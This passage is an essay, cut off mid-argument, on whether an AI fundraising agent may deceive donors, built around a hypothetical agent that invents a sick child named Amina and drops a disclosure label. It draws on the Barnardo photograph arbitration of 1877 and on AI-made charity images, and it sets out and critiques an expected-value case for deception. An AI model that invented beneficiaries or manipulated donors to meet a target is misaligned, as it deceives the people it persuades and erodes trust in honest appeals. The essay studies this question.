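# Should an AI agent deceive people for a good cause? The evidence from charity fundraising

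## The question and the distinctions it needs

Charities raise money by persuading donors to pay for help they will almost never see. Since the 1870s, fundraisers and their critics have argued over whether a charity may deceive donors, for instance by staging a photograph or making up one person to stand for many, when the money does real good. Some AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by acting in the world, already raise money, so the question now applies to them too.

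Suppose a malaria charity gives an AI agent a mailing list and a single instruction, to raise as much money as possible for medicine that protects young children through the rainy season. The agent has true stories from the charity's clinics. It has also made up a story about a four-year-old named Amina, who has had a fever for three days and whose mother is carrying her to a clinic eleven miles away. The agent expects this story to raise more money than any of the true ones, and nobody on the mailing list can find out that Amina does not exist.

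The set-up is realistic because AI agents have already raised money for charity. In 2025 the agents of the AI Village, an experiment that gives AI agents their own computers and a shared goal, chose charities, opened donation pages and wrote appeals. One of those pages, *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium* on JustGiving, raised $503, according to AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap*. Tekofsky's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that a second attempt a year later raised $510.

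Is the agent permitted, required or forbidden to use Amina? An act is forbidden if doing it would be wrong, required if not doing it would be wrong, and permitted if doing it would not be wrong. Someone could therefore defend the invention by arguing that the agent may use Amina, or make the more demanding argument that an agent which sticks to its true stories does something wrong, because children die who could have been saved. Both defences assume that the medicine works, the charity spends its money well and extra donations save lives, so the dispute is only about the means.

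### Persuasion, deception, lying and manipulation

An AI agent can do more than a chatbot without being prompted. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, lists four features: an agent keeps a memory across interactions, makes multi-step plans, uses outside tools to carry them out, and acts without a person approving each step. A chatbot writes a fundraising letter when asked, while an agent also picks the recipients, sends the letter, counts the gifts and rewrites the letter for those who gave nothing. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, defines agents by this loop of acting, observing and adjusting. The loop matters for Amina because an agent that keeps whatever wording raises the most money could invent a child without anyone asking it to.

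Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to influence what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the word this way and distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts, reasons and evidence and leaves the person free to weigh them. For example, an agent persuades rationally when it emails a donor the cost of protecting one child for a season and the trial results behind the figure. Some researchers use "persuasion" more narrowly, as the opposite of deception. The broad sense is more useful here because it includes persuasion by deception.

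To deceive is to intentionally cause or sustain a belief that one thinks is false, through words, pictures or omission. An agent deceives when it posts an AI-made portrait of Amina to make donors think she is a real patient, and they believe it. "Deceive" is a success verb, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) points out. If nobody believes Amina is real, the agent has only tried to deceive.

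Lying is narrower than deception. To lie is to state what one believes is false in order to be believed, as the agent does if it writes "Amina arrived at our clinic this morning". The portrait on its own is not a lie, because it states nothing. In 1977, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan imagined a man with no children who asks for money by saying that all his children need medical attention. If he therefore thinks his sentence is neither true nor false, he does not believe it is false, so by the usual definition he is not lying, although he is plainly trying to deceive. Other philosophers dispute this conclusion, but an agent could make the same argument about its sentence on Amina. That is a good reason to frame the moral question in terms of deception and keep the word "lie" for clear cases.

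True statements can also deceive, and philosophers call such a statement a palter. An agent might truthfully write that a supporter has pledged $10,000 and that gifts made this week will go alongside the pledge. It wants readers to infer that the supporter will pay only if they give, but the supporter has promised to pay regardless. The wording is accurate, yet the donor ends up with a false belief that the agent meant to produce. A milder case is the AI Village agents' closing appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!* Its totals match those AI Digest later published, but its title was literally untrue, because people could still give directly to Malaria Consortium after the page closed. Most readers probably took the title for the usual fundraising exaggeration, in which case it deceived few of them.

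Omission is harder to judge. If donors assume that the boy in a stock photograph is one of the charity's patients, an agent that notices this and leaves the caption vague sustains a false belief. If the agent doesn't mention what the charity pays its director, donors may have no belief about it. Some philosophers count both as deception. Others hold that keeping people ignorant differs from making them mistaken, and this report's definition follows them.

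Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, whether or not it conveys anything false. If the agent learns that a donor lost a daughter to fever and times its emails for the anniversary, it can manipulate her even if everything in the emails is true. Philosophers disagree about what the cases people call manipulation have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts their accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure that stops short of coercion. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation because misrepresenting the facts also bypasses informed reasoning.

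None of this makes emotional appeals dishonest. Graphic warnings about smoking are not obviously manipulative even when they tell the smoker nothing new, and a moral argument that asks people to imagine themselves in someone else's place works largely through feeling. The philosopher Robert Noggle has proposed a test, under which an emotion falls short when it does not suit the situation. Pity for a real child with malaria suits the situation, so an agent that tells the child's true story to arouse pity does nothing underhand. An email implying that anyone who closes it has killed a child fails the test, because the guilt it aims to arouse is out of all proportion. The test is harder to apply to Amina. The donor's pity does not fit her, because she does not exist, but it does fit thousands of children in her position, and someone defending the invention will point to them.

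It is also unclear whether an AI agent can deceive at all, because deception requires intention and belief, and researchers disagree about whether AI systems have either. Some define AI deception by its effects instead. *AI Deception* (2025) looks at whether a system's signals systematically induce false beliefs that lead people to act in the system's favour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which builds on a definition by Ward and colleagues, adds the condition that the system does not operate as though its claim were true. The agent meets this condition because it describes Amina to donors but orders no medicine for her and leaves her out of the patient numbers it sends to the charity. An agent that had garbled a real case file would order the medicine and count the child. Engineers call that kind of garbling hallucination, and it is not deception.

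*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a purely behavioural definition of deception as useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model chose what it did. The model's reason hardly matters for donors, since they hold the same false belief regardless. It matters more in ethical theories that judge an act by the intention behind it.

### Three families of ethical theory

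Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. It may leave people worse off, which they call outcome harm, and it always involves process harm, because it fails to respect a person's ability to deliberate. A donor who gives $20 because of Amina may suffer no significant outcome harm. Ethical theories disagree about whether the process harm can outweigh the lives that the $20 helps to save.

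Act consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available act has better consequences. The classic utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, measured consequences in pleasure and pain. A consequentialist can count other things as good or bad, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives false belief as an example of something that might count as bad in itself. Each donor's false belief would then have to be weighed against the benefit to the children, but the view still doesn't rule out deception in advance. If using Amina has better consequences than anything else the agent could do, the agent is required to use her, and sending the best true story is wrong.

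Nobody knows an act's consequences beforehand, so consequentialists often work with expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives the example of an act with a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60 per cent chance of one worth −3. Its expected value is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.2, so it is slightly better than doing nothing. If the chances were 35 and 65 per cent, the expected value would be −0.2. An agent that is a little too confident that no journalist will go looking for Amina can therefore mistake a negative expected value for a positive one. Hooker adds that people often lack the information for such calculations, that getting it takes time, and that they lean towards answers that suit them. For these reasons nearly all consequentialists recommend deciding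 by ordinary rules, including a rule against lying. An act consequentialist can therefore tell the agent to follow that rule and still hold that breaking it would have been right in a particular case.

Rule consequentialism goes further and holds that an act is right if it accords with the rules whose general acceptance has the best consequences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* describes the contrast as one between evaluating individual actions and evaluating types of action. The money Amina alone would bring in no longer settles the question, which now depends on what would happen if fundraisers in general felt free to invent a patient whenever they judged that it would do more good. Donors might stop believing any of them. Philosophers have argued over a broader version of that prediction since the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's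 *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) lists D. H. Hodgson and John Harsanyi among those who think trust would break down in a society where everyone calculated case by case, and Peter Singer and David Lewis among those who think it would not. If trust held up, rule consequentialists would lose much of their reason to forbid Amina's deception, so their position depends on empirical facts about donors.

Duty-based ethics, or deontology, judges choices by whether they conform to moral norms. In its most familiar form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), some choices are forbidden however good their effects. An agent may not break a norm even if doing so would lead others to break it less. So if the AI agent has a duty not to deceive donors, it may not use Amina even to drive two less scrupulous charities out of business. Augustine and Kant forbade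 every lie, but moderate deontologists allow some, such as a lie to a would-be murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Donors have done nothing comparable to lose their claim to the truth, so a moderate who permits Amina has to justify it by the lives saved.

### Why charities, and where the comparison may fail

Charity fundraising comes close to isolating the question of whether deception is an acceptable means, because hardly anyone objects to ends such as giving children malaria medicine. Arguments about deceiving people for a good end tend to stall because the two sides disagree about the end. When supporters and opponents of a war argue over whether a government was right to mislead voters about it, much of their disagreement is about the war itself. Fundraisers are also often sincere. A fundraiser who dresses a child in rags for the camera may well believe that the picture helps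 the child, and so resembles an AI agent working for a good goal more closely than an ordinary swindler does.

Donors are also easy to deceive. According to *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents influence one another, a deceiver has to be able to work out what the target cannot independently verify and keep a false story consistent. The first task is easy for a fundraiser because donors are usually far from the work they fund. Someone reading an appeal in Leeds has no practical way to check who came to a clinic in northern Nigeria last week. A customer who buys a bad kettle finds out by using it, but a donor who pays for medicine never sees whether it arrived or whether Amina was there to take it.

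The Chartered Institute of Fundraising's *A picture worth a thousand words* traces the dispute from Thomas Barnardo, who ran homes for destitute children in Victorian London, to AI-generated images. Barnardo had children photographed barefoot in rags and then again clean and cared for, and in 1877 the practice ended up in court. About 150 years of such disputes provide evidence of what fundraisers thought they could justify and how the public reacted. Nobody yet has comparable evidence for AI agents.

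The comparison is weakest on accountability. Barnardo could be publicly questioned about his pictures and held responsible for them, and anyone who runs a charity today knows the same could happen to them. An AI agent has no job or reputation of its own to lose. People at the charity that uses it and the company that built it have both, but if the agent sends thousands of different emails, they may not know what it told any one donor. The historical record comes from people who had reason to fear exposure, so it may understate how much a persuader without that fear would deceive donors.

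The other weak point is that a company can run far more copies of a single agent at once than there are charities, and the copies share their dispositions, whereas each charity makes up its own mind. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions that AI systems may be able to coordinate just because they are copies, without the bargaining that people need. If one copy concludes that inventing Amina is justified, others with similar tasks will probably conclude the same about their own inventions. A charity that makes up a child can hope that the rest of the sector stays honest and that donors keep trusting appeals, but an agent has much less reason to hope so. Its choice looks more like adopting a rule than performing a single act, which brings act consequentialism closer to rule consequentialism than it usually is for a human fundraiser. Copying also has an advantage, because a developer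 who finds the fault can correct every copy it controls with one update, which no regulator has been able to do with charities.

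## When a charity appeal deceives: staged, representative and AI-made images

Thomas Barnardo had to defend his photographs before arbitrators, who took evidence under oath and compared several of the pictures with the facts. Their findings show in detail how a picture made for a good cause can mislead, so the case is useful for finding a general test of when an appeal deceives.

### The Barnardo arbitration of 1877

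Barnardo's homes for street children took in more than £20,000 in gifts and earnings in a single year, and much of their advertising used photographs. *The Camera and Dr. Barnardo* (Trachtenberg, 1975) describes the before-and-after pictures, which Barnardo issued as pairs of cards with titles such as "Once a Little Vagrant" and "Now a Little Workman". According to *Barnardo* (Kingsley, 2013), the public could buy the cards for sixpence each or five shillings for twenty, and each had an appeal for money on the back.

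Barnardo's success made him enemies, including George Reynolds, a Baptist minister who accused him of mismanaging the homes, treating the children cruelly, profiting from the donations and publishing false photographs. Reynolds alleged that Barnardo tore children's clothes to make them look worse off, and that he had photographed a boy named Fletcher with a shoeblack's box although the boy had never been a shoeblack. Reynolds had his own motives, since the arbitrators found that he had offered to drop every charge if Barnardo gave up a rival project, a coffee house to draw drinkers away from the gin shops.

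The two men put the charges to three arbitrators, who sat for months and heard dozens of witnesses. Barnardo refused to say whether he had written abusive letters about Reynolds under the name "Clerical Junius", Reynolds's lawyer withdrew, and nobody cross-examined Barnardo's witnesses, so the findings in Barnardo's favour deserve some caution. The findings against his photographs are more reliable, because he admitted that some of the pictures were not accurate.

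The Spectator's *Dr. Barnardo's Case*, published on 27 October 1877, reprinted what the arbitrators had found about each picture. A Mrs Holder had sent her daughters to the home poorly but decently dressed. A photograph of the eldest showed her barefoot in a tattered dress, selling newspapers in the street, although she had never sold newspapers or been in that condition. The youngest sister's face appeared on a collecting box above the false caption "A little waif six years old, taken from the streets".

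Other pictures came closer to the facts. "The Raw Material as we find it" shows five boys huddled together at night as the home's beadle, a kind of patrolman, finds them with his lantern. He had found them separately, in circumstances that the arbitrators considered fairly similar. The caption described a single meeting with a group of boys who all entered the home the next day, but only their entering the home was true. "Pitch and Toss" shows five boys at a street game that some of them had played.

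Barnardo's secretary had defended such pictures in a circular of 1876, explaining that some were "typical", meaning that they stood for a whole class of street children and not for the child shown. Bad weather, among other things, had kept the homes from photographing many rescued children in the state in which they arrived. In a fuller version of the argument, which Trachtenberg quotes, the homes admitted to waiting for a fine day and then photographing a less destitute child, with "suitable additions or subtractions of clothing".

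Barnardo made the same case in his magazine, *Night and Day*, in November 1877. *The pictured child in Victorian philanthropy 1869-1908* (Paris, 2001) connects his argument with a photograph of a girl whom the homes had presented as an orphaned match-seller. Her indignant mother told the hearing that the description was wrong. Barnardo conceded that the photograph was not literally true of the girl but insisted that it was true of her class "to the minutest detail". His alterations did not always exaggerate the misery. The homes once gave a newly arrived family extra clothes before photographing them, for decency's sake.

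The arbitrators rejected the "typical" defence. They held that this use of "artistic fiction to represent actual facts" was morally wrong, and that without strict control it might grow into "a system of deception dangerous to the cause". The second objection matters even to someone who cares only about the children. Barnardo had cited the art photographer Oscar Rejlander as a precedent, but Rejlander exhibited his posed scenes as art, while Barnardo published his as fact.

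They found no evidence that Barnardo had spent donations on himself, and they agreed that the homes deserved support. Donors could check their receipts against published lists, and professional accountants had approved the books. A writer in The Spectator also thought it unfair to suspect him of theft and urged the public not to ruin useful institutions because of him, but rejected the defence that the photographs were "typical". The writer argued that the purpose of using photographs instead of sketches is "to create an impression of actuality", so Barnardo might as well have made false statements about the children.

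The charity survived. In the year of the arbitration, Barnardo opened a free day school in east London that grew from fewer than 300 pupils to more than 1,000 by 1896, and a century later his homes were still among the largest charities in England. He gave up the before-and-after cards but kept photographing children for the homes' own records. He also still used staging. In June 1893, as Paris recounts, he put ninety recently rescued children on the stage of the Albert Hall, and he habitually dressed such children in rags for the occasion.

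### Four questions to ask of an appeal

The case suggests asking what the audience comes to believe, whether that belief is false, whether the maker intended or foresaw it, and whether it matters to the decision to give.

The Spectator gave the reason for starting with what the audience believes. A sketch and a photograph of a barefoot newspaper girl could look the same in every detail. But in 1877, someone who saw the sketch would probably have concluded, correctly, that London had such children, while someone who saw the photograph would have wrongly concluded that this girl was one of them.

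Deception requires intention, so a charity does not deceive just because it foresees that a few careless readers will misunderstand. But if it knows that readers take a staged picture for a record, and keeps quiet because the picture works better that way, it is sustaining their false belief on purpose. The secretary's circular proves that by 1876 Barnardo's homes knew that some of their pictures did not record the life of the child in them, but a donor who saw only the collecting box had no way of knowing this.

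Whether a false belief affected a donor's decision helps to settle how serious a deception is, but not whether there was one. The belief affected the decision if, without it, the donor would have given less or given to someone else. People who paid to take homeless children off the streets might have hesitated on learning that the Holder girls' mother had sent them in decent clothes. The false belief that the five boys in "Raw Material" were found together probably changed few gifts, because boys found separately need a home just as much.

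The Spectator pointed out that the sum the British gave to charity was large but limited, and that a great success for one appeal left less for the rest. A donor who believed the picture of the Holder girl may have passed over an honest appeal for children who were worse off. Barnardo's supporters could make the serious reply that donors were right about everything important, since the homes existed, helped children and accounted for the money, but this leaves out the effect on other charities.

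### Re-enactments, composites and matching offers

Most re-enactments are harmless. A nurse who vaccinated thirty children before the photographer arrived may repeat the movement for the camera. Viewers who think the injection is real wouldn't care about the mistake unless they were also wrong about what their money buys, as they would be if the clinic had run out of vaccine.

A charity that changes a girl's name in an appeal without saying so is, strictly speaking, deceiving readers, because it wants them to believe the false name. But hardly anyone gives to a child because of her name, and the change may protect her. The charity can avoid even this deception by stating that it has changed names. It is more questionable to also change her age, her illness and whether she recovered, because these details affect what donors think they are paying for.

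A charity might create a composite case by taking a flood from one family's story, a father's death from another and a child's malaria from a third, and giving all three to a single mother. Every detail is true of someone, and each may be fairly common. But if each misfortune strikes one family in ten, independently of the others, only one family in a thousand suffers all three. Readers therefore get a false idea of how badly off the charity's families usually are, even if they don't mind that this mother doesn't exist. Real misfortunes tend to cluster, so the true figure would be higher, but the charity would need to know that figure before it could call her typical.

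An old photograph can mislead through its caption alone. Suppose an appeal for this year's drought uses a picture from a drought six years ago. This is a mistake if the editor misread the date, but it is deception about how urgent the need is if the editor chose the old picture because this year's look less desperate. The editor might answer that this drought is just as bad and that no photographer could get there in time. Barnardo's secretary said much the same about the weather. The editor could make that argument openly by printing the photograph's date.

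A donation-matching offer can fail all four questions without any picture. Suppose the charity advertises the $10,000 pledge from the earlier example as a match, although the supporter will pay it regardless. A donor gives $50, believing that the charity will end up with $100 more than it would have otherwise, but it ends up with only $50 more. The charity knows this and advertises the match to make people give. The donor overestimates the gift's effect by a factor of two, and that error bears more directly on the decision to give than anything in the picture of the Holder girl.

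Some matching offers are partly true. If the supporter would otherwise have given the money to another charity, the donor's $50 does bring in a second $50, but the other charity loses it. Or the supporter may really pay only as much as donors give, but the campaign reaches its $10,000 limit every year. An individual donor then has no effect on the match, because other people's gifts would have used it up anyway. A charity could also argue that donors don't take matching offers literally, just as most readers probably didn't take the AI Village agents' "last chance" title literally. If so, the offer does not deceive them, but the charity would then have to explain why the offer should raise any extra money.

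### AI-made images from 2023 to 2025

Image generators have made "typical" pictures very cheap to produce. During Ramadan 2023, Charity Right, a British charity that provides school meals abroad, ran two sets of advertisements on Reddit. One used photographs its team had taken in the countries where it works, and the other used images from Midjourney, an AI image generator. PetaPixel's *Charity Allegedly Uses AI Images in Advertisements* (2023) reported that Reddit users noticed a child with eyes of different colours and a young girl with a moustache.

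Charity Right's *AI vs Team* (2023) explains why the charity ran the test. The charity wanted to protect children's dignity and identity, spend less on pictures and look after the staff who travel to take them. It had considered that some people might call the images fakery, but it went ahead because it already used illustrations and stock photographs to reflect the kind of communities it works with. This reasoning is close to the secretary's argument of 1876. The charity also mentioned that real children cannot change their emotions at a photographer's request. Victorian photographers had met the same difficulty. According to Murdoch's *Imagined orphans*, Samuel Reed, the boy in one of Barnardo's before-and-after pairs, testified that Barnardo had pressed him to smile.

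Charity Right left the AI images unlabelled because it thought a label would make the results less clear. The comparison therefore depended on viewers taking the images for photographs, which goes further than foreseeing that they might. The charity had deliberately left some mistakes in the pictures, but relying on viewers to spot an error such as a misshapen hand is not disclosure. It is less certain how much the false belief mattered, since the charity does feed children. One Reddit user asked how anyone could trust a charity to feed hungry children if it could not get a photograph of one. Charity Right did have such photographs and was using them in the other half of the test, so it cannot claim that it had no honest picture available.

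In a later account in *Charity Right*, Abbas (2025) says the charity revealed its use of AI after the campaign and asked the public for opinions. He says it now keeps real photographs for stories that build long-term trust, and uses AI images for quick tests and for advertisements aimed at people who don't yet know the charity. New donors may therefore see an AI image of a child before they see a photograph of a real one.

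Amnesty International did label its images. At the end of April 2023, its Norwegian branch posted AI-made scenes of police and protesters in Colombia, including one of police pulling a woman away. The post marked two years since the start of mass protests in which a UN report held the police responsible for at least 28 deaths. In Vice's *Amnesty Uses Warped, AI-Generated Images to Portray Police Brutality in Colombia* (2023), Amnesty explained that it used AI for protesters' safety, because many had covered their faces for fear of the security forces and those who had not were still at risk. The images bore the words "Illustrations produced by artificial intelligence", and Amnesty said it had chosen vivid colours and left imperfections in so that nobody would mistake them for photographs.

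Amnesty did not deceive viewers who read those words, because they would have correctly believed that the police had abused protesters without believing that this particular woman existed. Other viewers may have missed the label, which Irish Legal News' *Amnesty criticised over use of AI-generated images* describes as small and in the bottom-left corner, but Amnesty was at least trying to prevent the mistake. It removed the images after heavy criticism. Vice objected that Amnesty had real photographs of the protests and had posted the images alongside an interview with Leidy Cadena Torres, a protester who lost an eye. The safety argument, though strong for people in hiding, is much weaker for someone who has already chosen to speak in public.

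In October 2025 the Guardian reported that AI images had spread widely among aid agencies. PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* reports that the United Nations took down a video with AI "re-enactments" of sexual violence in conflict after the Guardian contacted it. A video by the children's charity Plan International that included AI imagery stayed online. Wilkins's *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money* notes that Plan had used such images in a campaign against child marriage.

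The case for avoiding real faces is strongest with subjects like these. *Artificial Authenticity*, a University of East Anglia study of 171 AI images from 17 organisations, found that some organisations use invented images to spare people the distress of reliving what happened to them in front of a camera. But calling an AI video a "re-enactment" is misleading unless it is based on a real event. The nurse with the syringe repeats something she did that morning. An AI video repeats something only if its makers worked from a particular person's testimony, and viewers can't tell from the pictures whether they did. If they did and they explain this, the invented face is like a changed name, but otherwise the video is closer to a composite case.

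Alenichev, who studies global health images at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, doubts that protecting people is the main motive. He told the Guardian that agencies are turning to synthetic images because they are cheap and "you don't need to bother with consent". He had collected more than 100 such images from aid campaigns. In *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*, a comment in *Lancet Global Health*, Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025) called the practice "poverty porn 2.0". Critics use "poverty porn" for pictures that use poor people's suffering to shock richer people into giving. The images repeat stock scenes, such as cracked earth and children with empty plates. Hann (2025), in *The ethics of using AI imagery*, adds that a picture that shows no real person still influences how people see whole communities, which raises the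 separate question of those communities' rights. But he thinks it may be high-handed to condemn all such images, because small organisations in poorer countries often cannot afford a photographer.

### The "typical" defence when no real child is shown

The "typical" defence is stronger in one respect when the child is invented, because a charity that publishes a synthetic portrait makes no false claim about an actual child. Barnardo told the public something false about a particular girl, whose mother could come to the hearing and object. If viewers know that a portrait is synthetic, they can only take it to represent a class of children, which is how Barnardo's secretary wanted people to take his photographs.

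If viewers do not know that an image is AI-made, the defence is weaker than Barnardo's. The eldest Holder girl did live in his home, and the five boys in "Raw Material" had come in from the streets. Donors who believed those pictures were wrong about the children's circumstances, but the homes had taken the children in. The AI agent invented its patient, Amina, so donors who believe in her are wrong both about her circumstances and about the charity having helped her.

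Calling a picture typical is also a factual claim that needs evidence. Barnardo maintained that every published picture represented hundreds of real street children, and he had met a great many such children himself. But an image generator produces what is typical of the pictures it was trained on. For *The elephant in the room*, Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) asked Midjourney for doctors helping children in Africa, and one result showed an elephant as the doctor. Errors that look plausible are more worrying. In *Artificial intelligence, real racism*, Sadki (2026) reports a talk in which Alenichev described asking for Black African doctors treating poor white children. The system failed at first. A more complex prompt produced the scene, but in further versions the doctor gradually became white and the children Black.

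A charity can reduce this problem by checking an image against its own records, and an AI agent with access to thousands of case files might do so more thoroughly than Barnardo could. But people choosing pictures to show a typical case have rarely used statistics. Paris points out that newspaper sellers were the most visible of the children who traded on Victorian streets, yet they seldom appeared in the hundreds of pictures of street traders that charities published. Charities also left out the head lice, bruises and emaciation. They chose pictures that suited their appeals, and an agent that keeps whatever image raises the most money would gradually do the same.

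A charity that wants only to represent a class of people could ask the same software for a drawing, at no extra cost. Yet nearly 70 per cent of the images in the University of East Anglia study were photorealistic by design. A charity may choose realistic pictures because it finds they hold people's attention, without wanting to fool anyone, but it can foresee that viewers will take an unlabelled one for a real photograph. The public also seems unpersuaded by the "typical" defence. In a British survey, 69 per cent of people opposed AI-made fictional examples of the people a charity helps, according to Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* (2026).

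A photograph of a real child can still mislead donors. Alenichev argues that charities have long given photographers briefs that work much like AI prompts, often in language the charities would be very uncomfortable publishing. Hann quotes him calling the result "marketing in the style of photojournalism". If a brief specifies a crying child alone on cracked earth, and the photographer finds one in a village where most children are well, donors may form a false belief about the village even though the photograph is genuine.

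### What a label can and cannot fix

A clear label corrects the belief that a picture records a real person or event, and in some projects there is little else to correct. For its "Gallery of Hope", the charity Breast Cancer Now used AI to create photographs of women with incurable breast cancer as they imagined themselves in the future, if they had more time. What viewers learn about the women's hopes came from the women themselves. Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, praises the project, although he opposes AI stock images of poverty. Artists have also worked with refugees to reconstruct experiences as AI images. From a label on such an image, viewers can learn both that it is artificial and whose memory it is based on.

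Amnesty's label, "Illustrations produced by artificial intelligence", was less informative. Viewers could learn from it how Amnesty had made the pictures, but not whether the scene of the woman and the police followed a real incident. Vaguer wording can be worse, since "Based on true stories" under a composite case invites readers to think that one family went through all of it. Labels also don't help people who never see them, and anyone who reposts an image can crop out the label.

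Even if every donor reads the label on an AI-made image, they can still be misled about the people it represents. If a charity shows a skeletal child and states that AI made the picture and that it represents the children in its clinics, donors will still conclude that those children are starving. If most of them have mild anaemia, the charity has deceived its donors with a correctly labelled image. A label also doesn't remove the stereotypes that Alenichev and Hann object to.

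Labelled AI images can also undermine trust in real photographs. Sam Gregory, who heads the human rights video network WITNESS, warned in PetaPixel's *‘It Devalues Photographers’* (2023) that images like Amnesty's force journalists and human rights defenders to prove that real footage is real. He added that governments could prepare the public to dismiss such footage as fake. This harm needs to be weighed separately from deception, since it doesn't involve Amnesty deceiving anyone.

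The agent could easily label Amina honestly, by stating that she is not a real child and that it made up her story and portrait to show what happens to many of the children the charity treats. If the clinics' records confirm this, the appeal deceives nobody who reads the label. But an agent told to raise as much as possible may predict that the label will reduce donations, and leave it out. It would then be relying on donors' false belief that Amina is real to raise the extra money, and would need to show that the children's need for the medicine justifies this.

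## The consequentialist argument for deceiving donors

An AI agent that passes Amina off as a real patient can defend itself without claiming that she is typical. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The deceptive appeal raises more money than the best honest appeal would.
2. The extra money does great good.
3. The harms of the deception, including lost trust, are smaller than that good.
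4. An act with the best available consequences is permitted, or even required.
5. So the deception is permitted, or even required.

Act consequentialists accept the stronger version of premise 4. People who think morality doesn't always require doing what is best can accept the weaker version, but most deontologists reject both.

A charity can't establish Premise 1 by showing that a story about an invented child raises more than a dull leaflet, because a well-told true story might raise more than either. Premise 3 covers everyone's losses, so a charity has to count the donations that honest charities lose as well as those it loses itself.

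Some fundraisers reason in roughly this way. For *Fundraising through poverty porn* (2024), Mahmoud and Nang interviewed senior managers at 22 non-governmental organisations in Ghana about using pictures of poor people to raise money. All of them justified the practice, and one theme the researchers identified was that the end justifies the means. A manager they call Abraham thought the important thing was "what the money is used for and not how it was raised". Another, Kwabena, said that the pictures might be unethical but that society's welfare came first. An act consequentialist would instead say that if using the pictures had the best consequences, it would not be unethical.

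The interviews were about poverty imagery in general, and a genuine photograph of a hungry child may deceive nobody. A manager called Fauzan defended the pictures by their long-run benefits but insisted on "no deceit", and condemned charities that show the same project to two donors and take money from both for it. So people can accept that good ends justify undignified pictures but not false ones. The sample also included only organisations that were willing to take part, so it can't establish how common these views are.

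### How small the risk has to be

Suppose a malaria charity emails 100,000 people. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If it sends its best true story, 2,000 of them give, and if it sends a false one, 2,400 do. The average gift is £20 either way, so the true story raises £40,000 and the false one £48,000. The deception therefore gains £8,000. If a journalist exposed the deception, the charity would lose £500,000 in future donations.

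The expected cost of exposure is £500,000 multiplied by the chance that it happens. Deception therefore pays only if that chance is below 8,000 ÷ 500,000, or 1.6 per cent. At a 1 per cent chance, the charity comes out £3,000 ahead on average. At 3 per cent, it ends up £7,000 behind. Changing one input at a time moves the break-even point a long way:

| Change to the example | Gain from deception | Cost of exposure | Break-even chance of exposure |
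|---|---|---|---|
| None | £8,000 | £500,000 | 1.6% |
| False story raises the giving rate only to 2.2% | £4,000 | £500,000 | 0.8% |
| Average gift is £50 | £20,000 | £500,000 | 4.0% |
| Charity emails 1 million people | £80,000 | £500,000 | 16.0% |
| Exposure costs less | £8,000 | £100,000 | 8.0% |
| Exposure costs more | £8,000 | £2,000,000 | 0.4% |

In practice, a list of a million people contains ten times as many readers who might try to find Amina, and a charity with a list that long probably has more to lose. The figure of 16 per cent therefore makes deception look safer than it is. Improving the honest appeal also reduces the gain from deception. If a fundraiser spent another week on the true story and raised its giving rate to 2.3 per cent, the false story would bring in only £2,000 more, and the break-even chance would drop to 0.4 per cent.

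Premise 2 supports the argument less than it seems to. Suppose that £4,000 saves one child's life. The deception then saves two more children, while exposure would lose donations that would have saved 125. Two divided by 125 is again 1.6 per cent. The amount of good a pound does affects the gain and the loss equally, so the children's desperate need for medicine cannot justify taking a bigger risk with future donations. Their need matters more when the deceiver weighs harms that do not reduce donations, such as a donor's false belief about Amina, which looks trivial next to two lives.

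A charity that looks only at its own accounts can also misjudge the total effect. If half of the extra £8,000 would otherwise have gone to equally good charities, the real gain is £4,000 and the break-even chance falls to 0.8 per cent. If donors who leave after a scandal give half of their £500,000 to equally good charities, the real loss is £250,000 and the break-even chance returns to 1.6 per cent. Whether a scandal also makes people give less to honest charities is an empirical question, but if it does, the total loss could be far larger than the charity's accounts show.

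The deceiver would have trouble estimating any of this. Even the gain, which is the easiest part to estimate, takes a large trial to measure. If the charity tried each story on 5,000 people, it would expect about 100 gifts from the true one and 120 from the false one. If the stories worked equally well, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in six.

The chance of exposure is much harder to estimate. No charity has the records of thousands of similar lies that it would need to tell a 1 per cent risk from a 3 per cent one, and the public knows only about the deceptions that somebody exposed. The risk also lasts for as long as anyone keeps the email. A one-in-500 chance of exposure each year comes to about 2 per cent over ten years, which is enough to turn the expected gain into a loss.

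An honest fundraiser who is unsure of a forecast can ask the trustees or an outside expert, but a deceiver who asks is more likely to be exposed. The deceiver also wants a particular answer. In his lecture *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) warned that people easily "cook" their moral calculations, persuading themselves that a lie does them a lot of good and others little harm when its indirect harm is much greater than its gains. Hare was thinking of lies that get the liar out of trouble. Someone who lies for sick children is less selfish, but may have a fundraising target to meet, and can picture the children more easily than the donors who might stop giving in five years.

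### Whether consequentialists can forbid the lie

Consequentialists can treat these difficulties as a reason for a firm rule against lying, but they can recommend that rule without thinking it is always wrong to break it.

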